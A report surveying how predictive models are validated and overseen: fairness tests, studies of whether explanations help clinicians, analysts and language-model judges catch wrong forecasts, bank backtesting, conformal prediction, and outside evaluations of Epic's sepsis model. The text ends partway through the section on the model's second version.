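RISED, which Bellibatlu and colleagues published in May 2026, is a set of tests to run on a model before a hospital deploys it. One test groups patients by race, sex, age or insurance and measures how well the model ranks patients within each group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if the scores of the best and worst groups differ by no more than 0.05, taking sampling error into account. Another test checks calibration within each group. A separate test uses SHAP to check whether each patient's most important input is among the three most important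 overall, which must be true for at least 80% of patients.

Bellibatlu and colleagues trained models on six real health datasets. The models passed the SHAP test, which measures only whether explanations are consistent with each other, on all six. They failed the comparison of rankings on four, and the other two results were inconclusive. On records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, the gap in ranking performance between groups was 0.262, large enough that the model ranked some groups little better than chance. These results show that a model can have consistent explanations and still perform very unevenly across groups.

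The calibration test also passed on all six datasets, so whether a model counts as fair depends on the condition one picks. Some of the gaps also need careful interpretation. In a 2024 national health survey the gap was 0.328, but it fell to 0.221 without two groups that had only about 14 and 26 people in the test data. In another survey the gap came mainly from age. A model that relies heavily on age will tend to rank people of similar ages less accurately, which is a weakness but not necessarily unfair to anyone.

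The same tests on a German credit dataset covered only 200 applicants. The lowest selection rate for any group was 92% of the highest, which meets the American rule of thumb of at least 80%. The comparison of rankings was inconclusive, and Bellibatlu and colleagues treat all the results as a rough indication because the sample is so small.

RISED also compares scores with need, the comparison that revealed the problem with the care-management algorithm. This requires a measure of need that is independent of the model, which is hard to find. On the diabetes records, the scores had a correlation of 0.149 with the recorded outcome and 0.762 with the number of earlier hospital stays. The higher correlation does not show that the scores track need, because earlier stays were one of the model's inputs and also depend on who manages to get into hospital. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not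 use this test to pass or fail a model. They advise hospitals to obtain a separate measure first, such as the severity that a triage nurse records when the patient arrives.

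## Whether explanations help people catch wrong forecasts

Tests of accuracy and fairness draw on many past cases, but an overseer must decide whether to act on one new forecast. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe two mistakes an overseer can make. Over-acceptance, which they call overreliance, is agreeing with wrong advice, and under-acceptance is rejecting correct advice. They report that over-acceptance is more common in experiments.

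The share of correct decisions can hide both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, and a missed bad forecast costs ten times as much as needlessly rejecting a good one:

| Overseer | Good forecasts accepted (of 900) | Bad forecasts rejected (of 100) | Correct decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| Selective | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 445 |
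| Suspicious | 720 | 80 | 80.0% | 380 |

The first overseer is right 90% of the time but catches no bad forecasts. The suspicious overseer has the lowest average accuracy but also the smallest losses. An experiment that reports only average accuracy could therefore favour the wrong kind of explanation.

To test whether explanations help people catch wrong forecasts, researchers have to define "wrong". For electricity demand, it might mean missing by more than 3%. But one patient's outcome can't show whether a 20% risk of sepsis was correct, so researchers often use tasks with a known answer, such as a diagnosis, or plant faults in a model or its inputs.

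Testing whether an explanation helps requires comparing an explained forecast with the same forecast unexplained. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that a well-known experiment lacked this comparison. In that experiment, five anaesthetists forecast the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery, and they did better with a model's explained forecasts than with their own knowledge alone. Nobody tested them with unexplained forecasts, so the improvement may have come entirely from the forecasts.

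### Trust without outcomes

Many studies measure how much overseers trust or like an explanation. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and doctors about a model that forecasts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw five patients the model flagged as high-risk, with three explanations for each: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the high score. Participants rated their agreement that an explanation had increased their trust in the forecast on a scale from −2 to +2. The average ratings were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

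It is impossible to tell whether this extra trust was warranted, because the five patients had no outcomes to check the forecasts against. The researchers had created these patients by altering real records to raise the risk. The participants also never saw a false alarm that they could have rejected.

The explanations did change how participants thought about the patients. Participants ranked the five most important readings before and after each explanation, and moved an average of 0.68 of them. The study can't show whether the new rankings were better. Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main type of explanation for clinical models, based on what clinicians valued rather than on the wrong forecasts they caught.

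### Narratives about a household's electricity

*Quality Without Usefulness*, from May 2026, comes closest to testing how explanations of load forecasts affect decisions, but no people took part. Its judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older language models that had also written the narratives they judged.

An ensemble of decision trees forecast one household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Over 60 test weeks, the forecast errors ranged from 0.3% to 80.2%. The researchers computed SHAP values for each forecast and used the language models to turn them into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives of this kind scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

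The judges then made 2,730 judgments in five tasks. They always saw the model's inputs, usually with the SHAP values and often with the model's average error as well. The percentages show how often they were right:

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was (four categories) | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo as a further comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
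| Predict how the forecast would move if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Chance could explain all the differences in the first four tasks. Those tasks may also have left little room for a narrative to help. In the first, a judge who always answered "5–15%" would have been right in 29 of the 60 weeks (48%), more often than the real judges were with or without a narrative. The inputs seem to have contained little information that a narrative could convey about the size of the error.

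The placebo, a narrative written for a different week, tests whether readers respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. *Quality Without Usefulness* concludes that text raises confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise with the placebo fell just short of statistical significance, and in the first task a narrative did not significantly raise confidence once the judges had the SHAP values and the model's average error.

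The last task produced the clearest result. The researchers lowered the past consumption figures in cold weeks, raised them in warm ones, and ran the forecasting model again. They then generated new SHAP values and narratives, which accurately described how the model used the false figures. When asked whether each forecast was reliable, the judges recognised 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative and only 15% with one. The judges could see every input, and a winter week with summer consumption should have looked odd, but the narratives presented it as an ordinary reason for a low forecast.

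With sound inputs, the narratives also led the judges to call more forecasts reliable, 98.3% instead of 95.0%. A narrative roughly tripled the estimated odds of a "reliable" verdict whether the inputs were sound or corrupted, although the estimate for sound inputs is uncertain. The narratives seem to have made the judges more lenient in general, instead of confusing them about which inputs were false. An overseer who became more lenient in this way would accept too many forecasts.

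The task measured how well corrupted inputs were detected, which is narrower than detecting wrong forecasts. It counted every forecast from sound inputs as reliable, even though 19 of the 60 were off by at least 15%. Newer language models might notice the false figures, and people might react differently from any language model. *Quality Without Usefulness* suggests that the effect could be larger in people, who are often swayed by fluent writing, but does not test this.

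### When the highlight is in the wrong place

An overseer usually can't tell how faithful an explanation is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this matters with 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a fluctuating line, like an unlabelled chart of hourly load, and predicted whether an AI system would put it in class A or class B. A peak in one short stretch of the line meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the line contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to know where to look.

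The researchers used no real AI system, so they could set the accuracy of the highlight exactly. Depending on the group, it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that decided the class, but it looked equally convincing in all four. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Overlap of highlight and decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
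|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did little better than guessing at 70% overlap, and lowering the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A partly faithful explanation may therefore be almost useless to a reader who has no other information.

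Even fully accurate highlights helped only some of the 51 participants who saw them. Some predicted most lines correctly, but others stayed near chance, and 31 described a wrong rule when asked what the AI system looked for. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their success only when the highlights were fully accurate. A dispatcher or nurse who doesn't know whether an explanation is faithful therefore can't rely on their own sense of whether they understand the system.

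Baer and colleagues measured how well people predict a model, which is easier to test than whether they reject its mistakes. People who can predict a model may still fail to catch its errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people successfully predicted a model's output with the help of explanations, but that success did not carry over to the real task. Baer and colleagues' participants also had no knowledge of the field, whereas a dispatcher knows what a January evening normally looks like.

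### Clinicians with alerts, diagnoses and doses

Experiments in medicine have tested real clinicians, though more often on diagnosis than on forecasting. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Some had help from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

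Language models can now give reasons in words, which a doctor may find easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without help. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

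Radiologists who received step-by-step reasons were more accurate than those without help, by 12.2 percentage points, and than those with the bare diagnosis, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists using the reasons to judge whether the advice was right. Their figures for how often radiologists followed the advice support only part of this:

| Form of advice | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both right | Followed when both were wrong |
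|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice just as often when it came with step-by-step reasons as when it gave only a diagnosis. They accepted it much more often when it came as a ranked list of five diagnoses, which may have discouraged them from considering others.

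When GPT-4 wrote out its reasons, its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and radiologists followed right diagnoses at least as often. Together, these two effects account for at least 5 points of the 7.2-point gain. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which the advice was equally accurate in every form, the advantage of step-by-step reasons was no longer significant, though this left fewer cases to compare.

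People who receive a dose recommendation must decide whether to rely on it, as they would with a diagnosis or a forecast of an outcome. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 patients and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant across all eight clinicians. The four junior clinicians improved most. Average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10. It also rose among the senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

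For another ten patients, He and colleagues kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that inputs appeared with other inputs' contributions. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. Unlike the language models that received a placebo narrative, these clinicians evidently responded to the content. The result does not clearly show that they responded badly, because the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, and a doctor who becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation is reacting sensibly.

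Three specialists had also reviewed drafts of the proper explanations, and engineers had added constraints to the explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge. The overlap between the ten highest-ranked inputs and the ones the specialists considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The constraints changed the explanations but not the dosing model, so they made the explanations more plausible without ensuring that they were more faithful to the model. If the model did something medically odd, a constrained explanation could hide it from the doctor.

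In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The interviewees saw real alerts, each with the three main reasons according to each of two explanation methods. The methods can differ because they measure different things. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, while the second did not list it.

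The disagreement between explanations did not worry the staff much, provided that the alert was accurate. But an overseer has to determine whether it is. Every alert in the interviews was accurate, because the researchers wanted to know whether a poor explanation would lead staff to dismiss a good alert. At the bedside, nobody yet knows which alerts are accurate. Two conflicting explanations might be a useful warning or just noise, and the interviews don't show which. The staff also expected to need explanations less once they had experience of a system's performance, in effect replacing explanations with a track record.

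### Fraud analysts

The best-designed experiments in finance study card fraud. This task is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting, because a transaction is already fraudulent or legitimate when an analyst reviews it. But the analyst is in much the same position as a loan officer, since both get a risk score from a model and have a short time to accept or refuse.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional analysts on real transactions. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. They were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

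The analysts did better with the explained score than with the score alone, but better still with no model at all. Someone who compared only the two scores would report that explanations succeeded. However, half of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than analysts see at work, and the accuracy figure counted a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions, and corrected both problems. The merchant's model automatically approves low-risk transactions and blocks high-risk ones, so analysts review only the uncertain ones. About 15% of these are fraudulent, and the new sample kept that proportion. Analysts could also pass a transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

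The new measure of success was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. For transactions of value *v*,

regret = [ Σ (β + δλ) × *v* over blocked legitimate transactions + Σ α × *v* over approved frauds ] / [ Σ (1 + λ) × *v* over all legitimate transactions ]

Here β is the chance that blocking a legitimate customer loses the sale, and δ is the chance that it also loses the customer's future spending, which is expected to be λ times this purchase. Each dollar of approved fraud costs the merchant α dollars. With invented values of β = 0.5, λ = 2, δ = 0.2 and α = 3, blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs the merchant $90 and approving a $1,000 fraud costs $3,000, but an accuracy score would count each as one mistake.

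Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two placebo conditions, in which analysts received random or irrelevant explanations. They found no evidence that explanations from any of the three methods improved decisions beyond what the model's score achieved. Since the analysts were the same, the change in result suggests that the experiment's design made the difference. The study covered only three analysts at one merchant, and finding no evidence of a benefit does not prove that there was none.

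Interviews with analysts suggest one reason explanations might not help. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports analysts saying that all the features of a legitimate transaction may matter about equally. A list of the top few then gives the false impression that something stands out. LIME's explanations also kept showing the same feature, and an explanation that hardly varies between cases cannot help anyone separate good cases from bad. This repetition is probably why the analysts in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues liked LIME least.

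### Dermatologists who did better with explanations

The clearest positive result with specialists again concerns diagnosis, in this case of skin cancer. It followed a less conclusive experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, explanations made dermatologists more confident and led them to trust the classifier more, but their gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

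Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to judge whether each of 16 magnified images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the first round, the dermatologists saw only the classifier's answer. In the second, they also saw the one explanation in which the classifier had the most confidence, which named a feature doctors use to recognise melanoma and outlined its location on the image. Average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

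A dermatologist can easily check this kind of explanation by looking inside the outline for the named feature. This is much more direct than checking a heatmap, which marks an area without showing what is wrong with it. But the classifier learned to produce these explanations from examples that dermatologists had annotated, so the result only indirectly supports explanations that a separate method adds afterwards.

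The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, first without explanations and then with them at least two weeks later, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, because studies have found that radiologists remember few of the medical images they have seen. The dermatologists may also have improved simply by agreeing with the classifier more often, since its accuracy on test images was 86.5%, higher than theirs. In the eye-tracking records, disagreements with the classifier fell from 109 to 95 out of 753 cases.

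Those records do show that dermatologists examined the images with some care. They looked at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with an answer that came with an explanation, and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was about as large in the round without explanations, so the explanations do not appear to have prompted the extra looking.

Studies across medical imaging show a similar pattern. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations that named medical concepts or showed similar past cases were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Attributions more often improved only the opinions. The researchers call this evidence methodologically fragile, so the contrast between types of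 explanation can reasonably guide what to test next but is not yet a basis for choosing a product.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide how much effort to spend checking advice by weighing that effort against the benefit of being right. This account fits both the failures and the successes of explanations. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task alone, many people will accept the advice unchecked. For example, assessing a written justification for an answer about a text may take as much effort as assessing the text itself. An explanation reduces over-acceptance only if it sufficiently reduces the effort of checking.

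In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers, especially when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones, and they put a higher money value on explanations that were simple or came with a hard maze.

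Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, such measures reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. Participants in that experiment performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose explanations by how satisfied users are with them.

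Even a cheap check is worth making only if it finds enough mistakes to cover its cost. Suppose one forecast in ten is bad and missing it costs $2,000. A check that always finds the bad ones saves an average of $200 per forecast. It isn't worth making if it takes $300 of staff time, but it is if an explanation cuts that to $50. Suppose instead that reading the explanation takes $50 of staff time but exposes only 15 of every 100 bad forecasts, as in the earlier example of an expert judging plausibility. The average saving is then $30, which is less than the cost, so the overseer would do better not to read it.

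The mazes satisfied both conditions, since tracing a drawn route is quick and conclusive. Explanations of forecasts can come close to this when the fault is in the inputs and the overseer can check those inputs against information from outside the model. A nurse who sees that a high risk score depends on one implausible blood pressure reading can retake it, and a loan officer can compare the recorded income with the applicant's payslip. The participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had no such outside information, and most of them learned little even from perfect explanations.

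An explanation should have helped expose the corrupted household data, but the narratives made the fault harder to notice. *Quality Without Usefulness* recommends a separate signal, preferably displayed before the narrative, that compares the inputs with the range in the training data. A warning that this week's figures are far below those of any previous January gives the overseer something specific to check and is harder to obscure with a fluent narrative.

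If the inputs are sound and the forecast is wrong for some other reason, the overseer has to judge whether an odd explanation justifies rejecting the forecast. This depends partly on how good the overseer's own judgement is. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists it advised, so a radiologist who overruled it without a specific reason would usually have made things worse. The decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier example, rejecting every forecast with an implausible explanation lost three good forecasts for each bad one caught, so that policy is worthwhile only if missing a bad forecast does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This may well be true of a missed case of sepsis, but it is much less likely for an ordinary day's load forecast.

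## How forecasts are validated against outcomes

An overseer deciding whether to overrule a forecast needs to know how often the model is wrong, and only past outcomes can show that. Certification, a warranted statement that a model is good enough for a stated use, rests on the same evidence. The evidence has to come from forecasts like the ones the model will issue, for the people or places it will serve, and the measure of error has to reflect how much harm mistakes do. The model's error also has to be compared with a baseline. An average error of 2.5% means little until one knows that repeating an earlier day's demand gives an error of 5%.

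Forecasts can be checked against outcomes within hours on a power grid, but only after a year or more in lending. Sepsis affects a few patients in a hundred, while electricity demand peaks every day. Tests that work well in one sector can therefore be useless in another.

### Electricity demand

Demand forecasters get a new outcome every hour, so they rarely lack data. The main danger is testing the model with information it would not have in operation. If a developer picks test days at random, the model may have been trained on data from 13 and 15 January before it forecasts 14 January. Developers avoid this by testing on later periods. They train the model on data up to the end of 2024 and forecast January 2025, then add January's data, retrain and forecast February, and so on through the year. Each input should be the version that existed at the time, such as the previous day's weather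 forecast instead of the recorded temperature.

Time-series foundation models make it harder to keep test data separate from training data, because their developers train them on huge public collections that may already contain the test period. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) points out that this makes good forecasting difficult to tell from recall. Testing on data recorded after the model's training ended solves the problem, but only until those data are used to train the next model.

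An average over all hours can hide errors in the hours that matter. Suppose one model is off by 10% in the peak hour and by 1% in the other 23 hours, while another is off by 2% in every hour. The first has the lower mean absolute percentage error, 1.4% against 2%. But if the peak is 36,000 MW, the first model misses it by 3,600 MW and the second by 720 MW. An operator who has to meet the peak should prefer the second model. Grid operators such as PJM therefore report the error at the peak separately. Zhao, Xu and Xue also suggest measuring how long a model takes to recover after a shock and how long the system spends outside its operating limits.

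Planners who set reserves need to know how high demand might go, as well as the most likely figure. A model might forecast that demand has a 90% chance of staying below 38,000 MW. Over many days, demand should exceed such figures about 10% of the time, but this check alone is easy to pass. A forecaster could name an absurdly high figure on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth. A scoring rule prevents this by penalising figures that are far from the outcome. For a 90% figure *q* and actual demand *y*, the usual penalty is

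0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at least *q*, and 0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is lower

With *q* at 38,000 MW, the penalty is 900 if demand reaches 39,000 MW and 200 if it reaches 36,000 MW. The expected penalty is lowest when demand has a 90% chance of staying below *q*, so the forecaster cannot gain by overstating or understating *q*.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. For events that either happen or don't, such as a default, a common proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of zero and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

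### Storms that are not in the data

A test on past years covers only what happened in those years. When Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, load models that had done well on held-out data had to forecast record heating demand while power plants froze and sensors failed together. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, the errors of well-calibrated demand models grew to several times their usual size. Researchers usually test robustness by adding noise to the inputs or deleting values at random, but Zhao, Xu and Xue argue that neither resembles these events.

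One proposal is to build test cases from scenarios. A tester applies a specified change to real data, such as a heatwave of a given strength and length or the failure of a given share of sensors. The tester raises the severity in steps to find where the model starts to fail, and reports the settings along with the error. The scenarios should cover four kinds of problem: a short shock to one series, a breakdown in the usual relationship between several series, a lasting change in conditions, and a fault that spreads through the system.

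Zhao, Xu and Xue argue for the method in a position paper and do not test any models. They anticipate the objection that an invented disaster is less realistic than a recorded one, and reply that recorded disasters are too scarce to test a model thoroughly and that an invented one is useful if it preserves the structure of real failures. Their reply is reasonable for faulty inputs, because the metered demand is still the right answer when the tester corrupts a sensor reading. But nobody has metered demand in a storm colder than any on record, so the tester has to assume it, and the measured error is only as good as that assumption. Such a test can still expose a model that produces absurd forecasts in extreme cold.

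### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of putting a range around any model's forecasts, including a black box's, with a guarantee about how often the range will contain the outcome. In the simplest version, the forecaster sets aside *n* past cases that the model did not learn from and sorts the model's errors on them by size, ignoring their sign. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the forecaster takes the error at position

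*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and adds it to and subtracts it from each new forecast. With 99 past days and a 90% range, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error was 1,100 MW, a forecast of 36,000 MW gets a range from 34,900 to 37,100 MW.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors by size. If tomorrow is no different in kind from the 99 past days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, the outcome falls inside the range. The argument does not assume that the model is good or that its errors follow a particular distribution, but a poor model gets a wide range.

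The 90% is an average over all the past samples the forecaster might have drawn. With one particular sample of 99 days, the true figure will typically be between about 87% and 93%. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of days. If one day in five is very cold, the range could contain the outcome on 66% of those days and 96% of the others, and the overall figure would still be 90%. A dispatcher who relied on the range in a cold spell would then find the outcome outside it about a third of the time.

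The guarantee no longer holds when the new case is not exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries information. Electricity demand often breaks this condition because errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike, and new data centres can make this year's demand systematically higher than last year's. Adaptive versions of the method widen the range after a miss and narrow it after a success. They can keep the long-run share of misses close to 10% even when conditions change, but the misses may still cluster in the week of a storm.

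### A year of trading losses

A bank's trading-loss model makes a similar promise about how often it will be wrong. Its 99% value-at-risk is the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. To backtest the model, the bank counts the days on which the loss was larger, known as exceptions. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

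P(*k*) = [250! / (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where *p* is the true chance of an exception on any day. For a sound model *p* is 0.01. For a model with a true coverage of 98%, whose estimate the losses exceed twice as often as they should, *p* is 0.02.

Adding up these probabilities shows how little one year of results can establish. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the figures. A sound model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time, and a model with 98% coverage has four or fewer 43.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to three exceptions would let through fewer bad models, 26.2%, but would fail 24.2% of sound ones. No single limit keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses three zones:

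| True coverage | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is almost conclusive evidence that a model is flawed, because a sound model produces one only about three times in 10,000. A green result is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. The green limit detects a model with 95% coverage almost every time, but it detects a model with 98% coverage only 56% of the time.

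The consequences reflect this uncertainty. The capital a bank must hold is its modelled risk multiplied by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2.00 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the model. A bank with a sound but unlucky model therefore usually has to hold extra capital but can keep using the model.

More data would make the test more reliable. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceptions would fail a sound model about 8% of the time and pass a model with 98% coverage only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank's positions, the markets and probably the model itself will have changed.

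A bank's actual result for the day includes trades made after the model produced its estimate, which can cause an exception that doesn't come from an error in the model. The bank therefore also calculates a hypothetical result, as if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires the bank to count exceptions for both results and use the larger number. A day with missing figures also counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a bank's record.

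The count does not show how large each excess loss was or when it occurred. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile, while five scattered over a year may be chance, but both put the bank at the bottom of the amber zone.

### Ranking, calibration and alerts in medicine

Medical researchers usually begin with discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. They measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a well-calibrated model would then predict half the actual risk.

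Neither measure shows how often an alert is right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that sepsis follows. It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients it flags), its specificity (the share of other patients it leaves alone) and how common sepsis is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

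Suppose a model predicts sepsis with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and 3% of patients develop sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, it flags 180 of the 300 who develop sepsis and 970 of the 9,700 who don't, so only 16% of its alerts are right. In a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, 60% of its alerts would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity.

### The first Epic sepsis model

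In 2018, Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a penalised logistic regression simple enough to write out on a page. It converts a weighted sum of inputs into a risk and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the first large outside test, examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a much lower AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

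Much of the disagreement over the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model was about how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded the model's scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. A hospital that bought the model to find sepsis its doctors had missed needed the Michigan team's definition.

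Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depended on the timing. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and progressively removed the later predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
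| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Before any of these signs of treatment, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

One suspected reason for the drop is that antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage. It may not explain the whole drop, because predictions made early in a stay also use less information. Someone reading the model's weights could have seen that antibiotic orders raised the score, but not how much of the model's measured accuracy depended on them.

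In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within six hours. When they counted sepsis at any time during the visit or the hospital stay that followed, the figure rose to 31.4% of the same alerts. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, but a doctor deciding whether to act now needs the six-hour one.

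### The second version

Epic released the second version, the tree ensemble that each hospital can retrain, in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, is the largest outside test of it. Researchers followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems immediately after each had introduced the retrained model. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

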